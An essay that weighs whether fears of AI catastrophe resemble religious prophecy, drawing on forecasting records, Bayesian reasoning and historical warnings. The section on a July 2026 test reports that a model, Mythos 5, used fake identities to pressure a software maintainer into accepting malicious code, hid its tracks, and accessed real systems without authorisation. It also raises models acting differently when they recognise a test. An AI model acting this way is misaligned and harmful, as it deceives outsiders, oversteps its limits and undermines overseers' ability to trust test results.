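| It will change everything | They expect human extinction or a permanent loss of control | Good |
| A chosen few know about it | Some belong to a small network with its own vocabulary, but the arguments are public and many outsiders share the worry | Partial |
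| Some people will be saved | Extinction would kill believers and unbelievers alike | Poor |
| No event can refute the prophecy | Events can refute many of the smaller claims, but believers can postpone the final one | Partial |

We can learn little from the two good fits, because true warnings can have the same features. An astronomer who found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth next year would also say that the end was near and that it would change everything.

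### Who is chosen and who is saved

An anthropologist who studied LessWrong found religious patterns there, although 84% of those who answered a question about religion in the forum's 2016 survey held no religious views. The clearest example is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a member called Roko posted in 2010. Roko argued that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible but had not helped create it, so merely reading the argument would put a person in danger. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it and said the post had psychologically harmed some readers. Other members said the argument reminded them of what they had learned about God in Sunday school.

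Roko's Basilisk involves secret knowledge, a judge and a duty to act, so it fits the religious pattern almost perfectly. But it is a poor guide to the belief that AI will kill everyone. In *AI 2027*, for example, the AI does not judge people by whether they helped to build it.

The anthropologist also observed that prophecies usually criticise the present and call on people to change, and that we miss this if we ask only whether they came true. This fits many AI warnings, which condemn reckless companies as well as predicting disaster.

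People who warn about AI do not all belong to one group. Musk and Altman have both warned about it, despite fighting each other in court, and so have academics with no company to promote. This counts against the idea of a sect gathered round one teacher, but less than it might seem to. Rival churches await the same Second Coming because they read the same Bible. Many people who fear AI have likewise read the same few writers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their conclusions separately.

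The comparison is weakest on salvation. Thelot describes a typical millenarian story in six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a crisis that threatens humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, people have imperfect bodies, technology promises to free them, and many lose their jobs before a superintelligence threatens to kill everyone. A brilliant engineer then makes the superintelligence safe, and people live in abundance, perhaps as minds inside computers. Thelot suspects that only those who can afford the technology will be saved.

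Few people believe in all six stages. The promises of paradise come mostly from people like Nadia, who joined an AI company to cure diseases, while it is mostly people like Wendy who warn of extinction. Even people who hope safe AI will bring a wonderful future expect it only if the catastrophe does not happen.

Thelot also says the rescue can be secular, as when scientists divert an asteroid at the last moment. That makes the pattern so broad that it fits almost any story about people escaping a danger. The resemblance therefore cannot support Thelot's conclusion that AI warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

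### What a review of academic papers found

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the comparison in more detail. They searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 and reviewed 81 papers on existential risk from AI. Many of the papers defined dangerous AI by qualities such as consciousness or sentience without showing how a machine could acquire them. Some expressed an "almost messianic confidence" that machines would acquire them. Hardly any discussed the chips, money and politics that AI depends on.

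Bareis and colleagues also think that numbers make these forecasts seem more scientific than they are. A reader may trust an author who puts the danger at 5% more than one who admits they don't know, even if the 5% is a guess. Bareis and colleagues borrow the term "wishful worries" for problems we would rather have than today's.

Bareis and colleagues' criticism of the papers about consciousness is persuasive, but the case for expecting catastrophe doesn't depend on machines being conscious. A chess program can beat a person without being aware of anything. Their sample also leaves out much of the field, because AI companies and government testers publish many of their experiments on their own websites. They acknowledge that the two databases do not cover every scientific view.

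People who make the comparison are right that a story of sudden takeover presses people to act immediately. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, as saying that humanity had "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. Nobody could point to a day in 2027 on which humanity had failed to decide, even though the statement sounds like a deadline. In that respect it resembles the vague prophecies that helped some of the Millerites' successors to last.

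Bareis and colleagues go too far when they say that nobody can prove or disprove these futures. That may be true of a whole extinction scenario, but the scenario depends on smaller claims about how AI systems behave, which researchers can test.

### A test in which AI models deceived real people

Many people who fear AI expect it to deceive its makers. Researchers can give a current AI system a goal and see whether it deceives anybody, but they have no similar experiment for a prophecy about flying saucers.

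The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did so by accident in July 2026. It gave seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks, left their internet access on, and disabled the developers' misuse filters to see what the models could do. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

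In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. UK AISI had not told the model to deceive anyone, but it also had not told the model to leave outsiders alone.

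Mythos 5 may have thought that the people were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by repeating the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though Mythos 5 was especially prone to it.

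Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up made this untrue. Anthropic still faulted them for disregarding evidence that the systems were real and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

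These incidents show that a model can deceive people to reach a goal without being asked to, which supports one step in the argument for catastrophe. They do not show that a model has lasting goals of its own. Mythos 5 was trying to finish a task from UK AISI and did not try to break out of its test environment. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led it to believe that no permitted solution existed, although it misbehaved in others where it had what it needed to finish the task.

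UK AISI ended every run within an hour of its security alert, which also gives some support to people who think we can simply turn off a badly behaved AI. Switching the model off was easy once somebody had noticed what it was doing, but the misbehaviour began on 25 July and the alert didn't come until 28 July.

A catastrophe would require much more than this. An AI system would have to pursue aims that its makers could not correct, hide them well enough to escape detection, and defeat everyone who tried to stop it. Someone who thinks of AI as powerful but unreliable software could have predicted the incident without expecting any of that. The incident should therefore make people more confident that AI systems can misbehave in dangerous ways, but only a little more confident that one will kill everyone.

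### When good behaviour counts as bad news

Tests can also produce reassuring results. In another set of tests, UK AISI found that two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. Since the July incident, UK AISI and Anthropic have disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

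Belief in AI doom could come closest to a prophecy that nothing can refute in how believers interpret an AI's behaviour. If they take bad behaviour as proof that the AI is dangerous, and good behaviour as proof that it is hiding the danger, no test could reassure them.

But suspicion of good behaviour can be reasonable, and we can calculate when. Suppose Wendy thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is dangerous. She expects a safe model to misbehave in 1% of tests and a dangerous one in 20%. One bad result should raise her estimate to about 95%, while twenty good results in a row should instead lower it to about 1%, if the tests are independent.

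Now suppose that a dangerous model would detect nearly every test and so misbehave in only 2% of them. Twenty good results should then lower Wendy's estimate only to about 45%. She would be right to stay worried, though slightly less than before. If her estimate rises whatever the result, she has made her belief impossible to refute.

Researchers can also study how often models recognise tests, for example by making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work. Wendy can therefore ask for a better test, whereas Hiram Edson's followers had no way to inspect the temple in heaven. Her critics may still fairly wonder whether she would accept the result.

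### How well forecasters have done

A student of philosophy and religion argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that nobody can verify a prediction of human extinction, since nobody would be left to check it. This is true, but people can find out that such a prediction was wrong. Suppose Tom puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036 at 90%, and Priya puts it at 2%. If people are still in control in 2036, Priya will have given that outcome a 98% chance and Tom only 10%. The odds we give Priya's view over Tom's should then rise about tenfold.

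The same method hardly works for moderate estimates. If Tom had said 20%, he would have given survival an 80% chance, and the result would favour Priya by a factor of only about 1.2. Many worried researchers give estimates around 10% or 20%, so we need to judge them on other predictions.

The student thought those other predictions about AI had gone badly. A British report of 1973 described researchers' disappointment with 25 years of work on AI, and Japan spent $850 million on an ambitious AI project that failed in 1992. Climate scientists had done far better. One assessment looked at 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000 and found that all of them correctly predicted warming and 10 got the amount about right. The student concluded that predictions of an AI apocalypse were more like those of evangelical Christians than those of climate scientists.

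Recent forecasts have mostly been wrong in the other direction, underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting political events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

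AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Todd had forecast only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous one by the end of 2027.

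Other scorecards show worse results for people who expect rapid progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by August 2026, and four had missed their dates. The misses included Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is tiny, and the ledger deliberately picks the most prominent claims. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

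Forecasters can also be right about AI. The research group Epoch AI found that the median forecast for 2025 was close to the result on most of the benchmarks it checked. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected a score of 40% and the best result was 40.7%. Accuracy therefore depends on the question, but AI no longer always falls short of what was promised.

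### What forecasters do with their mistakes

Unlike Neal Chase, who boasted after years of failed predictions, Todd published the forecasts he had got wrong and explained why. In early 2025 he did not know whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misread how scores rise on a logarithmic curve, where a jump from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts then improved.

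Todd's mistake was easier to admit because it made his broader view look better. He had argued that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and progress turned out to be even faster than he had expected. Admitting that AI was much less powerful than expected would be a harder test of a forecaster's candor.

*AI 2027* comes closer to such a test because its title names a year. Todd, citing an update from the AI Futures Project, says events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. If that pace continues, the events it describes for the end of 2027 should happen between about spring 2028 and spring 2029. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

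Moving a date back by a year may resemble what the Millerites did, but the AI Futures Project can measure how far reality has fallen behind its scenario, while William Miller had no way to measure progress towards the Second Coming. The scenario also showed what the group thought most likely, rather than its median forecast for when the events would happen. This is a legitimate way to forecast, but it makes postponement easy. Readers would be right to stop taking the forecast seriously if the date moved back a year every year.

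Nearly all of this record concerns what AI can do and how much money it makes, so Nadia could have made the same predictions as Wendy and scored just as well. Good forecasts of AI's abilities support the claim that it will soon be very powerful, but they don't show whether people will lose control of it, and no forecaster has a record on that question.

New abilities also haven't transformed society as quickly as some people expected. Todd and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have a large effect on employment or economic output by now. Most people's working lives can stay much the same even when an AI system solves a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

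### What to watch for if the dates pass

The history of apocalyptic groups is most useful as a guide to how people behave. It suggests that believers may postpone a date, make it vaguer, or keep the community going after they lose interest in the prediction. People who fear AI could do the same, since their jobs and friendships may depend on the danger. But they do not all expect the end on one date, so they are unlikely to face a disappointment like the Millerites' in October 1844. Their estimates of the risk would more probably fall a little each year, and it would be easy to miss an estimate that should have fallen but did not.

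The comparison misleads when people use it to decide whether AI is dangerous. An engineer who studies deception in Mythos 5 may have the same longings as a follower of William Miller, but other people can read the engineer's transcripts and repeat the experiments.

If AI has not killed anyone on purpose by 2040, some campaigners will probably say that their warnings prevented the catastrophe, much as Martin credited her followers' light with stopping the flood. Unlike Martin, they could be right. Engineers might have found a flaw that made AI systems deceive their makers, and fixed it because people had worried about it. But the campaigners should then be able to name the flaw, show what the systems did before the repair, and explain why nobody would have fixed it without the warnings.

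## Does finding purpose in a warning make it less credible?

Suppose a critic proved that Wendy expects an AI catastrophe mainly because she wanted her life to matter. We would learn something about Wendy, but her motive has no effect on how hard a superintelligent AI would be to control.

Philosophers call it the "genetic fallacy" when someone rejects a claim because of how another person came to believe it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had a skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing. Kahane says that even if the disease shaped Marx's theory of alienation, anyone who wants to reject the theory has to find flaws in the reasons Marx gave for it.

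The writer C. S. Lewis met this mistake so often that in the 1940s he named it "Bulverism". A Bulverist assumes that an opponent is wrong and goes straight to explaining how he came to be wrong. Lewis imagined that five-year-old Ezekiel Bulver discovered the method when he heard his mother answer his father's correct remark about triangles by saying that he only said so because he was a man.

Lewis uses the example of a man whose accounts show that he has plenty of money. Nobody can find out whether this is wishful thinking by studying the man's mind. In a passage reprinted by Futility Closet (2023), Lewis says the only way is "to sit down and work through the sum yourself". If the sum is wrong, the man's wishes may explain the mistake. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes another part of the essay, in which Lewis says that Bulverists credit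 themselves with reasons and their opponents only with causes.

Lewis's rule works well for a sum that anybody can check in ten minutes. The case for expecting an AI catastrophe could take years to check, and nobody can yet check some of its steps. Most people therefore have to decide whom to trust, and a speaker's motives are relevant to that decision.

### When the cause of a belief counts against it

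Kahane agrees that we should normally judge someone's reasons and ignore their biography. But if Wendy had decided what to believe about AI by flipping a coin, her belief would be unjustified, because the coin would have landed the same way whether or not AI was dangerous. Kahane calls a process like this "off track". Self-interest, vanity and pessimism can be off track too, as when a doting mother admires what her son does but would have admired the opposite.

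The premises of a debunking argument are that a certain process explains why someone holds a belief and that this process does not track the truth. If both are true, the person is not justified in holding the belief. In Wendy's case, the premises would be that she believes in AI catastrophe because she wants to matter, and that this wish would have convinced her even if AI were harmless.

The second premise is plausible, since how much Wendy wants to matter doesn't depend on how AI systems behave. The first is much harder to establish. Every belief has some irrelevant causes. As Kahane points out, Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this is no objection to relativity. Boredom may likewise explain only why Wendy was reading *AI 2027* that evening. To debunk her belief, a critic would have to show that, because she was bored, the quality of the argument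 made no difference to what she believed.

Wendy's later reasoning also matters. Kahane allows that a person can form a belief for a bad reason and later find good reasons to keep it. If Wendy spent a winter honestly looking for flaws in her belief, it may now be justified, but if her wish to matter also determined which flaws she noticed, she has only rationalised it. An outsider can't easily tell which happened, and Wendy may not know either.

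Researchers could test whether wanting a role in preventing a disaster makes people worse at judging arguments about it. They could warn people about an unfamiliar danger, such as a hidden weakness in old dams, giving half of them a sound argument and half an argument with a mistake that a careful reader could find. Some people in each half would also learn that they could help prevent the disaster. If the offer of a role made people more likely to accept either argument, it would be influencing their beliefs regardless of the argument's quality. But people who expect to act on an argument might read it more carefully and reject the bad one more often, in which case wanting a role would make their beliefs more accurate.

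Even a successful debunking argument can show only that Wendy has no good grounds for her belief, not that AI is safe, as critics often want. It can also apply to both sides of a dispute, including the people who build AI because they hope it will save everyone.

### How much a motive weakens a warning

Bayes' rule shows how much less a listener should trust a warning from someone who wants a purpose. Suppose an engineer studying a new technology has a 60% chance of warning the public if it is dangerous, and a 10% chance of warning them by mistake if it is safe. Her warning is therefore six times more likely if the danger is real. A listener who starts with a 10% estimate of the danger, or odds of 1 to 9, should raise it to 40%, or odds of 6 to 9, after hearing the warning.

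Now suppose the engineer also longs for a purpose, and this leads her to warn in 30% of the cases where she would otherwise have kept quiet. If the danger is real, the chance that she warns rises from 60% to 72%, because 30% of the remaining 40% is 12%. If there is no danger, it rises from 10% to 37%. Her warning is now only about 1.9 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so the listener's estimate should rise from 10% to about 18%.

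| How often the motive turns silence into a warning | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Ratio | Listener's estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |
| 5% of the time | 62% | 14.5% | 4.3 | 32% |
| 30% of the time | 72% | 37% | 1.9 | 18% |
| Always | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |

The motive weakens the warning so much because an honest engineer would usually say nothing about a safe technology, so there are many cases in which the motive could produce a false alarm. But even in the last row, where Wendy would give a warning whether or not the technology was safe, the listener's estimate only falls back to the original 10%. A critic goes too far by concluding from Wendy's desire for a purpose that AI is *safer* than it seemed before she spoke.

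These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI. Biddlestone and colleagues found weak links between motives and conspiracy beliefs, which suggests that a wish to matter may not change many people's opinions. It could have a larger effect on who speaks in public, since many people who share Wendy's opinion never mention it to anyone.

Someone who wants to find a catastrophe but reports that there isn't one deserves to be believed. If the engineer studies the technology and says nothing, her silence is just as reassuring as it would be from somebody without the motive. Her wish for a purpose makes silence 30% less likely whether or not there is a danger, so the ratio between the two probabilities doesn't change.

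### When many people give the same warning

Five engineers who all want a purpose can still be convincing together if they reach their conclusions separately. Each warning multiplies the odds by about 1.9, so five of them should raise a listener's estimate from 10% to about 76%.

The result is very different if the five engineers belong to one group. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a shared longing for purpose makes all of them warn whatever they have found, and that otherwise each judges the evidence separately and honestly. Each engineer, taken alone, is just as reliable as before, but five warnings should now raise the listener's estimate only to about 12%, less than a single warning would. Even if the danger were real, five honest engineers would all warn only about 8% of the time, so when all five do, their shared motive is the most likely explanation.

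If one of the five kept quiet, the listener would know that the shared motive wasn't controlling the group, and the other four warnings should raise the estimate to about 98%. A real motive would affect some people and not others, so the effect would be smaller. Still, a group with some dissenters can be much more persuasive than one that agrees completely.

Derek Parfit made a similar point about attitudes that evolution has given everyone. In a passage Kahane quotes, he argues that if we would all have an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that we all have it is no evidence that it is justified. By this reasoning, agreement among everyone in Wendy's office in Berkeley should carry little weight. The survey of 1,580 AI researchers is better evidence, because the researchers disagreed too much for a shared longing to explain all their answers.

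If an engineer warns that a valve will crack under pressure, other people can test it, so they don't need to discount the evidence because of her motive. They should still ask whether she left out any tests that the valve passed, because someone who wants a particular answer may report only the evidence that supports it. Her motive also matters when her argument depends on a judgement that nobody can test, such as how quickly governments would react to a dangerous AI, because listeners then have to rely on her word.

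### Five warnings from people with a mission

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had a mission before he had anything to warn people about. Richard Rhodes writes in *Moonshine*, the first chapter of a history of the atomic bomb, that Szilard's deepest ambition was "somehow to save the world". In 1932 a friend told Szilard that people need heroism, and that only an attempt to leave the earth could satisfy that need and end wars. Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that he answered that if he wanted to help save mankind this way, he would probably go into nuclear physics. He had also read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities.

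The next year Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the most famous nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed large-scale atomic energy as "moonshine". While crossing a London street, he realised that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. Szilard gave the idea up when the evidence went against it, even though a critic could easily portray him as a man looking for a way to be a hero. Beryllium, his first candidate, didn't work, and neither did indium. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his secret patent on the chain reaction. Within weeks he heard that a German chemist had split uranium, and he cancelled the letter. Szilard recorded his memories in about 1960, so hindsight may have shaped them, but the dated letter is evidence from the time that he had given the idea up.

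Enrico Fermi thought there was only a remote possibility that uranium would produce a chain reaction, by which he meant about 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". In March 1939 Leo Szilard and Walter Zinn saw in one afternoon that uranium gave off neutrons when it split. Fermi found the same thing with a different experiment, so there was no need to ask whether Szilard's wish to be a hero had influenced what he saw.

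In later research for MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, Katja Grace examined how accurate Szilard's predictions were. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Szilard was right that a chain reaction was possible and that it could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. He also feared that Germany would build such a bomb, but the German programme ended up far behind the American one. His exaggerated fear of a competitor may be relevant when AI companies argue that they must build dangerous systems before their rivals do.

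The geochemist Clair Patterson came to Caltech in 1952 to measure the age of the earth. In *Duck Soup and Lead*, he remembers a colleague telling him that the work would be easy and would make him famous. He had to measure tiny amounts of lead and kept finding too much. According to Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out*, he and his colleagues found much more lead near the surface of the sea than further down, and the lead in Californian mountain snow matched the lead in the air of Los Angeles, 500 miles away. In 1965 he warned that Americans might be carrying up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors, much of it from petrol.

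Patterson campaigned against lead for the rest of his life. Between 1976 and 1980, American refiners cut the lead they put in petrol by more than half, and the concentration in people's blood fell by nearly half. He made his measurements before he had a mission, so the wish for a mission can't have produced them. But he had always enjoyed contradicting people. In *Clair C. Patterson* (1997), he describes standing up at school to correct his science teacher and says, "That was my job." Someone who likes that role may look harder for mistakes that everyone else has made, but may also see mistakes where there are none.

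The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland also had no cause to promote when they began asking what happened to the gases in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 they reported that the gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Rowland is supposed to have told his wife that the work was going well but looked like the end of the world. Both men then spent years urging governments to ban the gases. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on a treaty to limit the gases. Molina and Rowland had identified the right gases but had not predicted the hole, because they had left out the reactions in icy clouds that it depends on.

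Rachel Carson was already a bestselling author when she wrote *Silent Spring* (1962), her attack on the careless use of pesticides, so she did not need a cause to gain recognition. She told a friend that she would have no peace if she kept silent. Some critics assumed she was wrong and blamed her character, calling her hysterical and remarking that she was unmarried. The United States banned most uses of the pesticide DDT in 1972, after scientists found that it thinned birds' eggshells. The evidence for her warnings about cancer has proved weaker.

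Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, was just as committed and badly wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. That year he also helped found a group that campaigned for an end to population growth. The population has more than doubled since then, as he feared, but farmers produced enough food for most of the extra people, and famines became less deadly. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise over the next ten years as the metals became scarcer. The prices fell and he paid Simon, but he later said that his book had been too optimistic.

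### Why these cases can't tell us how often such people are right

Four of these five warnings were largely right, but this does not mean that people with a mission are right 80% of the time, because warnings that turn out to be right are more likely to be remembered. If lead were harmless, Caltech would have had no reason to publish an article about Patterson's 30 years of warnings.

The same problem affects stories of experts whose warnings people ignored. A reader of The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* remarked that he could start a blog for every major city and predict an economic collapse in each. He would be right about a few, but that wouldn't make him a genius. Bayesian Investor (2018), a blog by a professional investor, makes a similar point about an analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008. Thousands of equally competent people warn about problems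 at some company, and the blogger ignores most of them because their good warnings look too much like their bad ones.

To find out how often people with a mission are right, researchers would have to choose warnings without knowing how they turned out. They could take every warning of a serious danger in a few scientific journals from 1965 and have people who didn't know the outcomes rate how much purpose each scientist seemed to find in giving it. They could then check which dangers were real. This would still leave out people who couldn't get their warnings published.

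Individual cases can still help us notice things we might otherwise miss. Ord (2022) recommends treating the history of the atomic bomb as another traveller's account of a nearby country, not as a map.

### What Clarke and Eddy look for in a warning

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy try to work out which warnings deserve attention. Both had worked at the White House, where Clarke was counter-terrorism chief, and Clarke had worried about al-Qaeda before September 2001. They use the name "Cassandra" for an expert who correctly predicts a disaster and is ignored, after the woman in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed.

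In an interview with Big Think, Clarke says that he and Eddy look at the person giving the warning, the people who would have to act on it, the danger itself and the critics. Garber (2017), reviewing their book in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, says that they list 24 factors, which an analyst has to weigh by judgement because there is no formula. Clarke thinks the person giving the warning matters most. He says that Cassandras are recognised experts who rely on data, have typically never predicted a disaster before, and feel personally responsible for making people listen. In *Secrets in Life*, Altucher reports that Eddy compares them to sheepdogs, who think their job is to protect everyone else.

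Clarke and Eddy treat a sense of mission as a reason to believe a warning, while critics of AI doomers treat it as a reason for doubt. Both would need to know how common it is among people whose warnings were wrong. If Ehrlich and Patterson had an equally strong sense of mission, it can't help us decide which of them to believe.

The table gives a rough scoring of the five warnings by the information available when people gave them.

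| Warning | Recognised expert on the subject | Relied on data | No earlier predictions of disaster | Felt responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard, 1939 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carson, 1962 | Partly, as a marine biologist | Yes, mostly other people's | Yes | Yes |
| Patterson, 1965 | On lead, but not on medicine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ehrlich, 1968 | On animal populations, but not on farming | Yes, more on population than on food | Yes | Yes |
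| Rowland and Molina, 1974 | On chemistry, but new to the atmosphere | Yes, with calculations | Yes | Yes |

Ehrlich does about as well as Carson, and Szilard does worse than either on one of the criteria. Before he warned anyone about uranium, Szilard had predicted that Hitler would take power, kept two packed suitcases in his room in Berlin, and told a friend he would move to New York one year before the war. Anyone who distrusts people with a habit of predicting disasters would have ignored his warning about uranium.

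The blogger Bayesian Investor had similar trouble with the criteria. The criteria gave a somewhat low priority to the warnings about Bernard Madoff, whose investment fund was an enormous fraud. For several other warnings, the blogger's answer was "maybe". Other people might score all these cases differently, which is another weakness of the criteria.

One of Clarke's suggestions is more helpful because it isn't about personality. In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, he says that people with a real warning give their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong. Szilard's data on neutrons and Patterson's data on lead would have passed this test easily. Ehrlich's population figures would have passed too, but his forecast also depended on what farmers and governments would do, and the evidence on that was already starting to contradict him. Indian farmers harvested a record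 wheat crop the year his book came out.

Ehrlich also said that the famines would happen whatever anybody did, whereas Rowland and Molina said what would happen if people kept using certain gases. Predicting what a chemical will do is easier than predicting how billions of people will respond to a problem. This comparison is only suggestive, because it rests on five cases whose outcomes are already known.

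### Applying the criteria to AI

Clarke and Eddy chose Yudkowsky as their possible Cassandra for AI. On the technology site GeekWire, they call AI safety "his life's only work" and quote his view that this is "crunch time for the whole human species". He clearly feels responsible. They also thought nearly every expert expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, within 70 years. Bayesian Investor objects that fewer than half did, so Clarke and Eddy overestimated how much support he had.

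Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio fit the description of recognised experts much better than Yudkowsky does. But people who know how to build AI do not necessarily know how a society would lose control of it, just as Patterson knew more about measuring lead than about its effects on the body. Neither Hinton nor Bengio is known for predicting other disasters. Yudkowsky has been predicting this one for about two decades, so Clarke's rule about people who foresee a different disaster every year doesn't apply to him.

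There is far more data now than in 2017. When Mythos 5 invented false identities to get its code approved, the UK AI Security Institute published an account of the model's behaviour, and other researchers can challenge the institute's interpretation. Sceptics can check this part of the case for catastrophe, as they could Szilard's experiment, whatever they think of the people who are worried.

The rest has more in common with Ehrlich's forecast. Whether dangerous AI systems would actually kill everyone depends on how quickly they improve, what companies do after the first serious accidents, and whether defences keep up. Yann LeCun thinks defences will keep up, much as Ehrlich's opponents thought farmers would. People who predict catastrophe can reply that farmers can plant more wheat the season after a famine, while a single failure to control a superintelligence might leave no chance to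 try again. That would be a real difference, but it is itself disputed. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does at least imply that people could prevent the disaster by not building superintelligence, so on this point it is closer to Rowland and Molina's warning than to Ehrlich's.

Clarke also asks whether critics find fault with the data or reject the warning out of hand, a test close to Lewis's. Some critics do engage with the argument. Kraus, for example, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book by looking for the questions on which its case depends. Rensin, who thinks we long for AI to punish us, turns to psychology without first addressing the argument. But bad criticism doesn't make a warning true, since people can dismiss even a silly theory for bad reasons.

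Yudkowsky told Clarke and Eddy that nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, and that by the time anyone does, it will be too late to act. The climate scientist James Hansen made a similar point to Clarke when other scientists wanted more proof that the seas would rise quickly, asking whether they wanted him to melt Greenland. The risk of waiting too long is a good reason to act before the evidence is conclusive, but it doesn't make the danger any more likely. Someone could make the same argument about any disaster that gives no warning, including one that will never happen.

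Rabi's reply to Fermi is more useful here because it accepts the low estimate. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that she may have a deadly infection, and the patient puts the chance at 40%. She then learns that the doctor loves emergencies, and lowers her estimate to 18%. She is right to trust the doctor less, but she should still get tested, preferably by a doctor who doesn't love emergencies.
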